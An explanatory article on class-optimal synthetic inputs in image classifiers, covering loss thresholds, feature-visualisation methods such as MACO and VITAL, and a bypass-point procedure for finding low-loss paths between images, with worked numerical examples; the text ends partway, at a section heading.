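# Class-optimal synthetic inputs in image classifiers and what the connections between them reveal

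## What is a class-optimal input, and what does it mean to connect two of them?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "jackfruit". A class-optimal input is an image that the network assigns to a chosen class with near certainty. It may be a photograph of the object or a synthetic image, which a computer makes by adjusting pixel values step by step until the score is high enough. A synthetic image may not look like anything recognizable. Connecting two class-optimal inputs means finding a continuous series of images from one to the other, in which every image has a probability close to 1 for that class.

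### From pixels to loss

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Most experiments in this field use one of two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 dimensions. The classifier is a function f that maps each point in this d-dimensional input space to K numbers, one for each class. After training, the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine f, stay fixed while the image varies.

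The K raw scores are the logits. Write z(k) for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The exponentials make every term positive and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels out. The cross-entropy loss for class c is then

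L(f(x), c) = −ln p(c)

which is small when the network gives class c a probability close to one and large when it gives the class almost none. Some rearranging gives L = ln(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(z(k) − z(c)) over all the other classes. S is always positive, so the loss never quite reaches zero, although a computer may round it to zero. The formula also gives a feel for how far ahead a class must be. With two classes, a loss of 0.001 requires a lead of about 6.9 in the logit. With 1,000 classes, and the other 999 level with one another, it requires a lead of about 13.8.

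### The class-optimal set

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, define an "input mode" for a class as an image that minimises this loss. Taken literally, the definition would pick out a single best image, or perhaps none, because the loss can go on shrinking without reaching a minimum. In practice they accept photographs whose loss lies below a small threshold δ, along with images that an optimiser has brought to a very low loss. All inputs that meet the threshold make up the class-optimal set:

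M(c, δ) = {x : L(f(x), c) ≤ δ}

An input belongs to it exactly when the network gives class c a probability of at least exp(−δ). The table lists the probabilities for some losses.

| Loss | Probability of the class | Where the value arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Typical upper limit for the photographs that Vrabel and colleagues chose as endpoints |
| 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Their limit for synthetic images on an untrained network |
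| 0.001 | 0.9990 | Their threshold δ for a low-loss path |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | Roughly the lowest loss they saw on photographs for some newer networks |
| 0.693 (ln 2) | 0.5 | Below this loss the class is certain to be the top prediction |
| 2.303 (ln 10) | 0.1 | Ten classes exactly level |
| 6.908 (ln 1,000) | 0.001 | A thousand classes exactly level |

A threshold that suits one network may not suit another. The row for 0.05 covers vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained with heavy regularisation and altered copies of the training images. Even the best of the validation photographs that Vrabel and colleagues checked on these networks received a probability of only about 95 per cent, so none would count as class-optimal at δ = 0.001. They still joined some of these higher-loss photographs, typically with paths of three or more straight pieces, but the low-loss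 paths they report for other networks meet a much stricter standard.

The class-optimal set differs from the decision region, which contains every input on which class c has the highest logit, even if only slightly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) call the decision region a classification region in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) uses a strict inequality, so an input on which two classes share the top score belongs to no region.

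For δ below ln 2 (about 0.693), the class-optimal set lies wholly inside the decision region, because a loss below ln 2 means that class c has a probability above one half and no other class can match it. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, use a 50 per cent cut-off for the same reason and point out that stricter cut-offs give smaller sets nested inside the larger ones. The decision region also contains inputs outside the class-optimal set. If three classes receive probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, the first is the top prediction with a loss of 0.92. Membership of a decision region guarantees only a probability of at least 1/K, which on ImageNet allows a loss of up to 6.9.

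The difference between the decision region and the class-optimal set affects what we can conclude from a path. Suppose that two clusters of high-confidence images are connected only by a corridor of images on which the class leads with a probability of 40 per cent. The decision region is in one piece there, but the class-optimal set is in two. The decision region can also be in two pieces while the class-optimal set is in one, if the class leads in an outlying piece but never comes near certainty there. When δ is below ln 2, a path inside the class-optimal set also stays inside the decision region, but a path inside the decision region may leave the class-optimal set many times.

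The two sets also respond differently to a change in the network's overall confidence. Doubling every logit preserves the ranking of the classes on every image, so the decision regions do not move, but the losses change. In a two-class network, an image with a logit lead of 4 has a loss of 0.018. After the doubling, its loss is 0.0003, so it enters the class-optimal set for δ = 0.001.

### Why "manifold" is a loose name

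Vrabel and colleagues call M(c, δ) the "class-optimal manifold". It generally has the full dimension of the input space, although "manifold" in machine learning usually suggests a surface of far fewer dimensions. Standard networks are continuous functions of their pixel values, so a small enough change to an image changes the loss by as little as one likes. If an image x has a loss strictly below δ, so does every image in a small ball around x. The set where the loss is strictly below δ is therefore open, and it has full dimension wherever it contains anything. On CIFAR-10, this means one can move at least a little way from x in any of 3,072 independent directions. If the loss changes by at most m per unit of distance, the ball has a radius of at least (δ − L(f(x), c))/m. The edge, where the loss equals δ exactly, is thinner. Level sets of this kind normally have d − 1 dimensions, the figure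 that *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) gives for their local tangent space.

An open set is a manifold of dimension d under the strict definition, so the name is accurate but uninformative. Continuity alone would allow the set to be full-dimensional but tiny. Fort and colleagues speak of "class manifolds", but their "effective dimension" measures how widely the set extends, not its dimension as a manifold. They cut random flat slices through the input space and found how many dimensions a slice needs before an optimiser working within it can reliably reach 50 per cent probability for a class. For a trained network on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 were enough, which puts the effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072.

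Because the loss is continuous, any image with a loss strictly below δ is surrounded by infinitely many others that are also below δ, and short low-loss paths connect it to them. Finding a continuum of class-optimal images is therefore not a discovery in itself. Evidence is needed to show that such paths also connect images that are far apart.

### Paths, barriers and gaps

A path from image A to image C is a continuous function that assigns an image x(t) to every number t from 0 to 1, with x(0) = A and x(1) = C. The simplest path is the straight line, x(t) = (1 − t)A + tC, which looks like one picture fading into another. A path is low-loss if L(f(x(t)), c) ≤ δ for every t, which means that every image on it is in the class-optimal set.

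A straight line between two inputs often fails this test. The loss barrier of a path is the highest loss anywhere along it. The barrier gap, which Vrabel and colleagues define on the conference poster for their paper, is the barrier minus the larger of the two endpoint losses. If two photographs have losses of 0.02 and 1.30, and the loss peaks at 1.80 between them, the barrier is 1.80 and the gap is 0.50. The gap excludes loss that was already present at the worse endpoint. It is zero when the loss never rises above the loss at that endpoint, and it cannot be negative.

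A barrier is measured along a particular path, so a high peak on the straight line between two images doesn't rule out a low-loss path elsewhere. The usual way to look for one is to bend the line through an optimised intermediate image, called a bypass point. Two inputs lie in the same connected piece of the class-optimal set if at least one low-loss path joins them. If one low-loss path runs from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose peak is the higher of the two peaks, so that path is also low-loss.

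A successful path proves that its two endpoints are connected, whereas a failed search may only mean that the method was too weak. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) note in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* that success shows that two images share a path-connected component but does not rule out holes in that component. Even many successful pairs do not prove that the whole set is connected, since an isolated part may contain none of the images tested.

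### Which arrays count as images

All of these definitions depend on the domain, the set of arrays that count as inputs. A network will return logits for an array with negative brightness, or with values far beyond white, although no screen could display it. Fawzi and colleagues and Vrabel and colleagues both define their input space as the whole of d-dimensional real space. Swaminathan and Akgün do the same and state that the arrays on their surfaces need not stay within the 8-bit pixel range. The alternative is to admit only arrays whose entries all lie in the valid range. This corresponds to what *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* calls the decision region "in K", where K is a chosen subset of the input space.

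The valid images form a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. Every blend of two valid images is valid, so a straight path between them never leaves the box. A path that bends through a bypass point stays inside only if the bypass point does. Two images might therefore have a low-loss path in the full space but none within the box, so saying that they are connected in the full space is the weaker claim.

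Even inside the box, an ordinary image file could not store most points on a path exactly, because 8-bit files allow only 256 levels for each colour value. Vrabel and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach needs an input space continuous up to numerical precision. It would need adjustment for language models, whose inputs are discrete tokens.

### The origin of the idea in weight space

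Researchers first searched for low-loss paths between networks, not between images. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, and each finished network is a point in "weight space", which may have millions of dimensions. Researchers had generally believed that such solutions were isolated, and straight lines between them seemed to support this. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that halfway along the straight line between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the test error rose to 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. But they also found that a path with a single well-placed bend kept the loss and the error nearly constant. Working independently, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*,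 also found almost flat paths, and suggested that the solutions are points on one connected manifold of low loss. The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity, or linear mode connectivity when the loss stays low along the straight line, a distinction that *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) makes explicit. The idea of a single connected region remains a conjecture. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) states it as one, for a small arithmetic task, after repeating a successful path search ten times.

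Barrier figures from that literature do not carry over directly to images. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the peak loss minus the average of the endpoint losses, and *REPAIR* (2022) defines it as the largest rise above a weighted mix of the two. These definitions cause little distortion when both endpoints have almost the same loss, as two well-trained networks do, but the losses of two photographs can differ a great deal. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.02 at one photograph to 1.30 at the other, the barrier gap is zero, but the *BUMP* definition gives a barrier of 0.64.

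Studies of weight space keep the data fixed and vary the network, but Vrabel and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the image. This makes the condition easier to meet, because an image has to produce only one confident output, while a set of weights must do well on a whole dataset. Earlier work had also drawn paths between images. Fawzi and colleagues joined images within decision regions, and *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* describes straight, high-confidence paths from a photograph to images that people would place in another class. Vrabel and colleagues added a loss threshold along the path, tests on both photographs and synthetic images, and the proposal that connectivity is a general property of high-dimensional spaces.

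In one example, Vrabel and colleagues use GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and two synthetic images for the class "golf ball". The first partly resembles golf balls. The second, which they chose for contrast, contains only fine-grained patterns with no obvious meaning. Both have a loss of almost zero, and a single bypass point was enough to join them. The researchers suggest that systematically finding and linking such images would offer a new perspective on interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network arrives at its outputs.

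Only the output probability is measured along the path, and it stays close to one. The network might be using the same learned feature from end to end, some pattern that both images contain and a human viewer overlooks, or it might be responding to ball-like shapes at one end and a fine texture at the other. A similar caution applies in weight space, where Garipov and colleagues found that networks along a path of nearly constant loss made meaningfully different predictions. It is therefore unclear whether a low-loss path between two images shows anything about what the network has learned, or only that its output can stay the same while the image changes.

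## How is an image optimised for a class?

Input optimisation changes the pixels of a single image until the network's score for the chosen class is high enough. The basic method needs only the network and the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value), so it can run without any photographs.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
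2. Run the network forward on x and compute an objective J(x) for the chosen class, for instance its logit.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇J(x), which has one entry per pixel value.
4. Take a small step uphill: x ← x + η∇J(x), where η is the learning rate.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the loss is low enough.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update rule and notes that the problem is non-convex, so the loop can only be expected to find a local maximum. Which one it finds depends on the starting noise and the settings. The loop can also fail to converge, as it did when Vrabel and colleagues ran it on an untrained GoogLeNet. On an untrained network with much smaller inputs of 32 by 32 pixels, they reached losses below 0.0005 within 4,096 rounds.

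The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who wanted to interpret what the upper layers of a network represent (*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, 2009). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to convolutional image classifiers in 2013, using a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) collected the known tricks and combined several into a recipe that researchers still use.

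### Logit or cross-entropy?

The objective for a class can be its logit z(c), or it can be ln p(c), which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Since ln p(c) equals z(c) minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, its gradient is

∇ln p(c) = (1 − p(c)) × [∇z(c) − Σ w(k)∇z(k)]

The sum runs over the classes other than c, and the weight w(k) = p(k)/(1 − p(c)) is class k's share of the probability not assigned to c. The bracketed term is therefore the gradient of the chosen class's logit minus a weighted mean of the gradients of the other logits.

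The factor in front shrinks as the network becomes more certain. It is 0.999 when the class has a probability of 0.001, as when 1,000 classes start out equally likely, and 0.001 when the probability reaches 0.999. When the loss is small, the factor almost equals the loss. The gradient of the logit has no such factor, so it can stay just as large as the network becomes more certain.

Vrabel and colleagues report that cross-entropy tends to give less recognisable images, and say the reason is unclear. One reason may be that an image can reach a probability of 0.999 while it is still mostly noise, and adding more of the object after that barely improves the cross-entropy. Raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 improves ln p(c) by only 0.0009, although the class's logit has to rise by 2.3 relative to the others.

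This explanation is weaker for the many experiments that use Adam, which divides the step for each pixel by a running average of the recent size of that pixel's gradient. If the whole gradient shrinks a thousandfold, the steps return to nearly their old length once the average has adjusted. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of the class term and any penalty added to it, so it doesn't restore the balance between them. When the class term's gradient shrinks, a penalty of fixed weight can therefore cause most of the change in the image.

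The objectives can also push the image in different directions. In a two-class network, for example, the optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other class's logit, without adding anything that belongs to the class. Olah and colleagues call this the standard explanation for why optimising logits gave them better visual quality. They also suggest that it may simply be harder to optimise through the softmax function. They tried a reformulation with the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is usually easier to optimise, but it seemed no better than the raw probabilities. The gradient still contains the factor 1 − p(c) after that reformulation, so the trial does not rule out the shrinking gradient as a cause.

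An image with a high logit for one class may still be assigned to another, because the other class's logit may be higher. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made images for ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, with the logit-maximising method of Olah and colleagues. The network assigned only 21 per cent of them to the intended class. Some of these failures may come from the constraints that the method adds, but an image that raises the logit for one dog breed may well raise the logits for several others too. Whichever objective produced an image, its classification loss must be checked to establish whether it is class-optimal.

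To generate synthetic golf balls, Vrabel and colleagues used a compromise objective, half of a dot product multiplied by the square root of a cosine similarity. If the target is a single class logit, the dot product is that logit, and the cosine similarity falls when the other logits become large, whether positive or negative. This objective keeps rewarding a higher class logit after the probability has saturated, and it gives less reward for pushing the other logits far below zero.

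### Why the plain loop produces noise

If the image is unconstrained, a logit may have no maximum. In the simplest classifier, where z(c) = w · x + b, moving x further along w raises the logit forever and only adds contrast to the image. Many convolutional networks are piecewise linear, so far enough out along any straight line the logit changes at a constant rate, and if that rate is positive, the logit has no maximum. In networks that normalise their internal signals for each image, as transformers do, the logit may level off instead.

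Keeping the pixels within their valid range ensures that a maximum exists, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has one. A penalty on large pixel values also works. For a linear score w · x, maximising w · x − λ‖x‖² gives x = w/(2λ), so the image's pattern comes from the network's weights and its contrast depends on the researcher's choice of λ. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through their internal features, still uses a penalty of this kind to visualise features.

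Limiting the contrast does not make the image legible. Olah and colleagues found that even with a carefully tuned learning rate, the plain optimisation loop produces images full of noise and high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels. If the loop runs long enough, the images also show some of what the unit normally detects, but the noise dominates. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which visualises concept directions inside networks, likens these artefacts to those in adversarial examples.

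The number of pixels explains part of this. Suppose that the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input run from 0 to 1 and that the gradient of the class's logit has an average size of 0.01 per value. If the network is roughly linear over small changes, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by about 15. A loss of 0.001 requires a lead of only 13.8 when the other 999 classes have equal logits. A viewer would hardly notice the shift.

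That arithmetic does not explain why the patterns are so fine. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect, but they suspect strided convolutions, which move their filter several pixels at a time, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values. Both leave chequerboard patterns in the gradient. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a vision transformer, with ten optimised images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and such patterns are also rarer in networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

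### What each remedy changes

With a smoothness penalty, the optimiser maximises the class score minus a multiple of the penalty, which is usually total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. Both methods also suppress edges, which are legitimate high-frequency features, and an edge-preserving blur only partly fixes this.

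Random transformations also change the objective. The loop shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so it maximises the average score over many versions of the image. Patterns that depend on exact alignment therefore gain little on average. For example, a one-pixel shift swaps the black and white squares of a one-pixel chequerboard. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. According to Fel and colleagues, deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and for modern architectures no number of them is enough.

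Fourier parameterisation changes the path the optimiser takes but not the objective. It represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. Olah and colleagues let the optimiser adjust the strengths of these waves, scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and they separated the colour channels in a similar way. If a broad wave has ten times the scale of a fine one, a plain gradient step moves the image a hundred times as far along the broad wave for the same pixel gradient, because the scale enters once in the gradient and again in the step. The objective keeps the same maxima, but the optimiser may reach a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images, because their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, leaving no finished result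 to compare.

MACO, Fel and colleagues' method, turns this preference into a hard constraint. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of variables and removes the penalty weight. It also fixes the total energy of the image, so the logit can no longer grow through contrast alone. The only random transformations left are cropping and added noise, and the loop runs for 256 steps.

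Fel and colleagues say that the constraint keeps their images in the space of natural images, which is too strong, since natural magnitudes with random phases give only a cloudy texture. The measured gains over the earlier Fourier method are still clear:

- **Closeness to photographs of the class.** The score is a distance in a network's internal features. It fell from between 1,815 and 1,837 to between 1,097 and 1,473 on the three networks they tested.
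- **Recognition by other networks.** Six other classifiers assigned 48 to 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier method.
- **Use to people.** In a study with 174 participants, people who had seen MACO images were better at predicting which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more. People who had seen the older images did not differ significantly from people who had seen none.

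A third score, the FID (which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images), improved much less, for example from 250 to 231 on one vision transformer. Fel and colleagues also measured the trade-off between realism and the logit. When they removed the random crops, the noise and a final transparency mask, the logit on that transformer rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 211 to 325. MACO is still in use, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction.

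### Borrowing from real images

A stronger remedy is to restrict the optimiser to images that a generator can produce. A generator is a second network, trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser adjusts this list instead of the pixels. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. It keeps the model fixed and optimises the text prompt until the classifier responds to the resulting picture. It maximises the logarithm of the probability for a class, but the raw activation for a feature inside the classifier. Its use of probabilities for classes fits Olah and colleagues' finding that the trouble with optimising them disappears under a strong generative prior.

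VITAL uses statistics of real images without a generator. To visualise a class, Görgün and colleagues run a random selection of training photographs from that class through the network and record the activations in a few layers. They then optimise an image until its activations have the same distribution. In each channel, they sort both sets of activations by size and compare those of equal rank. An image covered with forty dog faces matches poorly because it produces too many high activations. Sorting discards position, which may help explain why VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

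VITAL optimises an image so that the activations it produces inside the network resemble those produced by real photographs. The class logit isn't part of the objective, so a high class score is a by-product. The table gives the results for five ImageNet networks. The last three columns come from CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text.

| Network | MACO: intended class, same network | VITAL: intended class, same network | MACO: recognised by CLIP | VITAL: recognised by CLIP | Photographs: recognised by CLIP |
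|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% | 99.9% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 99.97% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet121 | 9% | 99.9% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44% | 99.8% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% | 90% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

The MACO figures in the first column seem inconsistent with the transfer scores that Fel and colleagues reported. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and Görgün and colleagues were running a competitor's method. But if the figures are even roughly right, most MACO images for most of these networks lie outside their class's decision region and so cannot be class-optimal. Nearly all the VITAL images lie inside the region, though not necessarily in the class-optimal set.

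The CLIP scores are the more independent evidence, since CLIP was not used to make the images. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised the VITAL images slightly more often than real photographs, which suggests that they are more stereotyped than ordinary photographs. The FID scores are weaker evidence because, as Görgün and colleagues concede, both FID and VITAL's objective reward features that match those of real images. On ResNet50, an older method called DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics, got a better FID than VITAL (36 against 59), yet CLIP recognised only 30 per cent of its images.

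In a study with 58 people, VITAL received many more high ratings than its competitors, both when participants knew the class name and when they compared the image for an internal neuron with photographs that activate it. In the hardest task, participants described an image without any hint, and the researchers scored the text similarity between each description and the true class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. People could evidently tell what its images showed, but VITAL had access to photographs of the class, so a recognisable dog in its output is weaker evidence about the network than one produced from noise would be.

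The same reservation applies, in varying degrees, to every remedy here. Maximising J(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty, means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)) × exp(J(x)). The first factor is a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible, independent of the network. A size penalty is a bell-curve prior on each pixel, and a generator is a far more detailed prior. According to Olah and colleagues, weak priors leave adversarial noise, while strong ones give realistic pictures in which it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

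*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the prior explicit. Its method finds the distribution closest to that of natural images, p(x), among those in which the activation s(x) reaches a required average. The solution is proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)), where β controls how strongly high activation is favoured. A diffusion model then draws samples from this distribution. In many dimensions, the single most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one, and sampling avoids this problem with optimisation. Under a bell-curve prior with unit variance on 150,528 values, for example, the most probable image is uniform grey, but typical images lie at a distance of about 388 from it. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on internal features of the vision model DINOv3, not on class outputs. The samples still depend on what the diffusion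 model has learned about natural images.

### One class, many optima

Even with the prior fixed, a class has many solutions. The easiest way to find several is to start from different noise or change the settings. Vrabel and colleagues obtained their two very different golf-ball images by varying the penalties and transformations. On the untrained network, they made the images in each pair differ by penalising high frequencies in only one of them. Other researchers have had limited success starting each run from the average of a different cluster of training photographs, so that it begins near a different aspect of the class.

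Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they recorded which channels respond together, regardless of position, and penalised similarity between these records. For one internal unit, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The method can mislead because rewarding differences sometimes adds unrelated details. Cadena and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search to find changes to an image that leave a unit's response intact.

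These methods still aim for extreme activations, which photographs seldom produce. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, instead collect varied images whose activation falls within a chosen range. Their optimiser pushes ten images apart in the feature space of a separate encoder until all ten are in the range. It then takes single gradient steps that keep new images inside the range and away from earlier ones. About 85 such steps brought the total to 500. For the "volcano" logit of an early ImageNet network, with a range of 50 to 60, the collection included lava running into water with no volcano visible. Volcanoes appeared at both low and high activations, which differed in the amount of lava and smoke.

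The volcano images were 5.58 apart on average, against 4.82 for an earlier sampling method. This comparison favours the newer method, which is designed to increase distance as measured by this encoder. A simpler test, in which every image started from the same random values, is more convincing. The images looked nearly alike without the term that pushes them apart, but varied when it was restored.

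Their set differs from the class-optimal set because it limits the logit rather than the loss. Their definition also requires the image to look natural, which they achieve with a generator. When they posed the same problem directly in pixels, with the same network and activation limits, the samples were noise.

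## How is a low-loss path between two inputs found?

The straight line between two class-optimal inputs usually crosses a loss barrier. Vrabel and colleagues find the image with the highest loss on the line, move it sideways until its loss is low, and redirect the path through it. Their method simplifies one that Stanislav Fort and Stanislaw Jastrzebski used in 2019 to study networks in weight space.

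### The bypass procedure

The search needs only the fixed network and the two images:

1. Choose A and C. The photographs in the main experiment had losses of roughly 0.0001 or less.
2. Blend A into C at 1,000 evenly spaced points and compute the loss of each blend.
3. Pick the blend with the highest loss and call it B.
4. Lower the loss of B by gradient descent, allowing it to move only at right angles to the line AC. The result is the bypass point, B′.
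5. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines, and compute the loss at 500 points shared equally between the two segments.
6. If the loss on a segment still exceeds δ = 0.001, treat the ends of that segment as a new pair and return to step 2.

Each round at most doubles the number of segments, so two rounds give a path of up to four straight pieces.

In step 4, Vrabel and colleagues ran 1,024 iterations of Adam with a learning rate of 0.005. On their conference poster, Vrabel and colleagues give 256 to 2,048 iterations as the usual range. The optimiser minimises

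L(f(x), c) + 0.1 × D(x) + λ × H(x)

where D is the mean squared difference between x and B, which keeps the new image close to the old one, and H is the image's total variation, the usual smoothness penalty. The researchers set λ by trial, between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ depending on the class and the setup.

These weights are hard to compare directly because D is an average and H is a sum. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 adds only 0.00001 to the objective through D. If neighbouring values in a 224 by 224 colour image differ by 0.1 on average, H is about 30,000 and contributes between 0.0003 and 0.15 to the objective. At the top of that range, lowering H by 1 per cent improves the objective by 0.0015, which is more than δ. A strong smoothness penalty can therefore keep the loss from settling below the threshold, which may be why λ needed adjusting by hand.

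The image B can move only within a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, which gives it 150,527 dimensions on ImageNet. One way to keep B in the hyperplane is to remove from every step s the part that runs along the line from A to C. If u is the direction from A to C, scaled to length 1, the step becomes s − (s · u)u.

This correction makes little difference at B. The loss along the line AC peaks there, so if the loss is smooth at that point, its slope along the line is zero and the gradient is already perpendicular to AC. After a step or two this no longer holds, and without the correction the image could move back towards A or C and reach a low loss without finding a way around the barrier.

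In principle, the restriction doesn't rule out any low-loss path. A and C lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane through B, so every continuous path between them crosses it. If a low-loss path exists, the hyperplane must therefore contain at least one low-loss image. But finding a low-loss B′ doesn't guarantee a path, because B′ may lie in a low-loss region that isn't connected to A or C, so step 5 has to check the segments.

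### A worked example with two pixel values

An image with only two pixel values, x and y, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that a two-class network gives the chosen class a logit lead of

g(x, y) = 10 − 20 exp(−(x² + y²))

so that the loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)). Far from the origin, the lead is close to 10 and the loss is tiny. At the origin the lead is −10. The loss therefore forms a flat plain with one steep hill in the middle.

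Let A be (−2, 0) and C be (2, 0). Both have a lead of 9.63 and a loss of about 0.00007. The straight line between them runs over the top of the hill, so B is the origin, with a loss of about 10. The hyperplane is the line x = 0, and B can move only up or down it. Suppose it moves up to B′ = (0, 2), where the loss is again about 0.00007. On the segment from A to B′, the point nearest the top of the hill is (−1, 1), with a lead of 7.29 and a loss of about 0.0007. The other segment is its mirror image, so after one round the loss is below δ along the whole path.

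If the optimiser had stopped at (0, 1.5), B′ would have had a loss of only 0.0004, but the segments would have passed closer to the hill. The highest loss on the left segment would have been 0.005, at (−0.72, 0.96). A second round could then push that point outwards to (−0.96, 1.28) and do the same on the right, giving a path of four segments whose loss peaks at about 0.0005.

Without the right-angle rule, gradient descent in this example can stay on the original line. From a starting point slightly off centre, such as (0.1, 0), it moves along the x-axis towards C and never leaves that line.

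A search can stall at the same loss whether or not a low-loss path exists. Exactly at the origin, the gradient is zero in every direction, so the optimiser stays there until something moves it off the peak, even though a low-loss path around the peak exists. If the lead were 10 − 20 exp(−x²) instead, the hill would become an endless ridge along the line x = 0. The optimiser would again stay at a loss of 10, but because no low-loss path exists.

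Keeping the class as the top prediction along a path is easier than keeping the loss low. In the original example, the lead only has to stay positive throughout, so a bypass point at (0, 0.92) is enough, although the loss then rises to 0.67. To keep the loss below 0.001, the bypass point must be about 1.87 from the origin, roughly twice as far.

### How little a photograph has to change

In their main illustration, Vrabel and colleagues connected two photographs of jackfruit on GoogLeNet. B is a blend of the two photographs, and B′ is almost indistinguishable from it. The largest value in B′ − B is between 1 and 5 per cent of the largest pixel value in the original image. To a viewer, the low-loss path and the straight line look like the same crossfade.

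The researchers also observed that matching images on the two paths differ by a single pattern at varying strength. This follows from the construction. The image a fraction s of the way from A to B is A + s(B − A), and its counterpart on the new path is A + s(B′ − A), so they differ by s(B′ − B). They found by experiment that such a faint pattern is enough to give a low-loss path.

Vrabel and colleagues compare their search for B′ to finding adversarial examples by gradient descent, except that they confine their search to a hyperplane and keep B′ close to B. The faintness of the pattern is then not very surprising, because tiny changes spread over every pixel can add up to a large rise in an ImageNet logit, and there's no reason for B to be an exception.

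Keeping the loss low along the segments is harder, because the pattern fades in gradually. Suppose the class leads 999 equal rivals by 16 at A and by 10 at B, and the pattern adds 6 to the lead at full strength and proportionally less at lower strengths. If the original lead falls steadily, it is 13 halfway from A to B, and the half-strength pattern adds 3, which brings the total back to 16. If the original lead has already dropped to 10 by the halfway mark, the total there is only 13 and the loss is 0.0023, so a secondary barrier remains. One bypass point therefore works best when the lead falls steadily towards a single low point.

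The path check covers only sampled images, so it could miss a narrow spike in loss between two samples. Swaminathan and Akgün give the same caveat about their work on decision regions, where they check predictions at sampled points rather than continuously.

A rough calculation suggests that sampling is unlikely to miss a large loss barrier on a path between photographs. Suppose two photographs differ by an average of 0.35 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 samples along the path, neighbouring images differ by about 0.0007 per value, less than a fifth of one step in an 8-bit file. If the gradient averages 0.01 per value and the network is roughly linear over such short distances, the class's logit can change by about 0.5 between a sample and the midpoint to the next one. That would multiply a small loss by about 1.7, so if the measured peak is 0.0009, the true peak could be slightly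 above 0.001.

### The two golf balls

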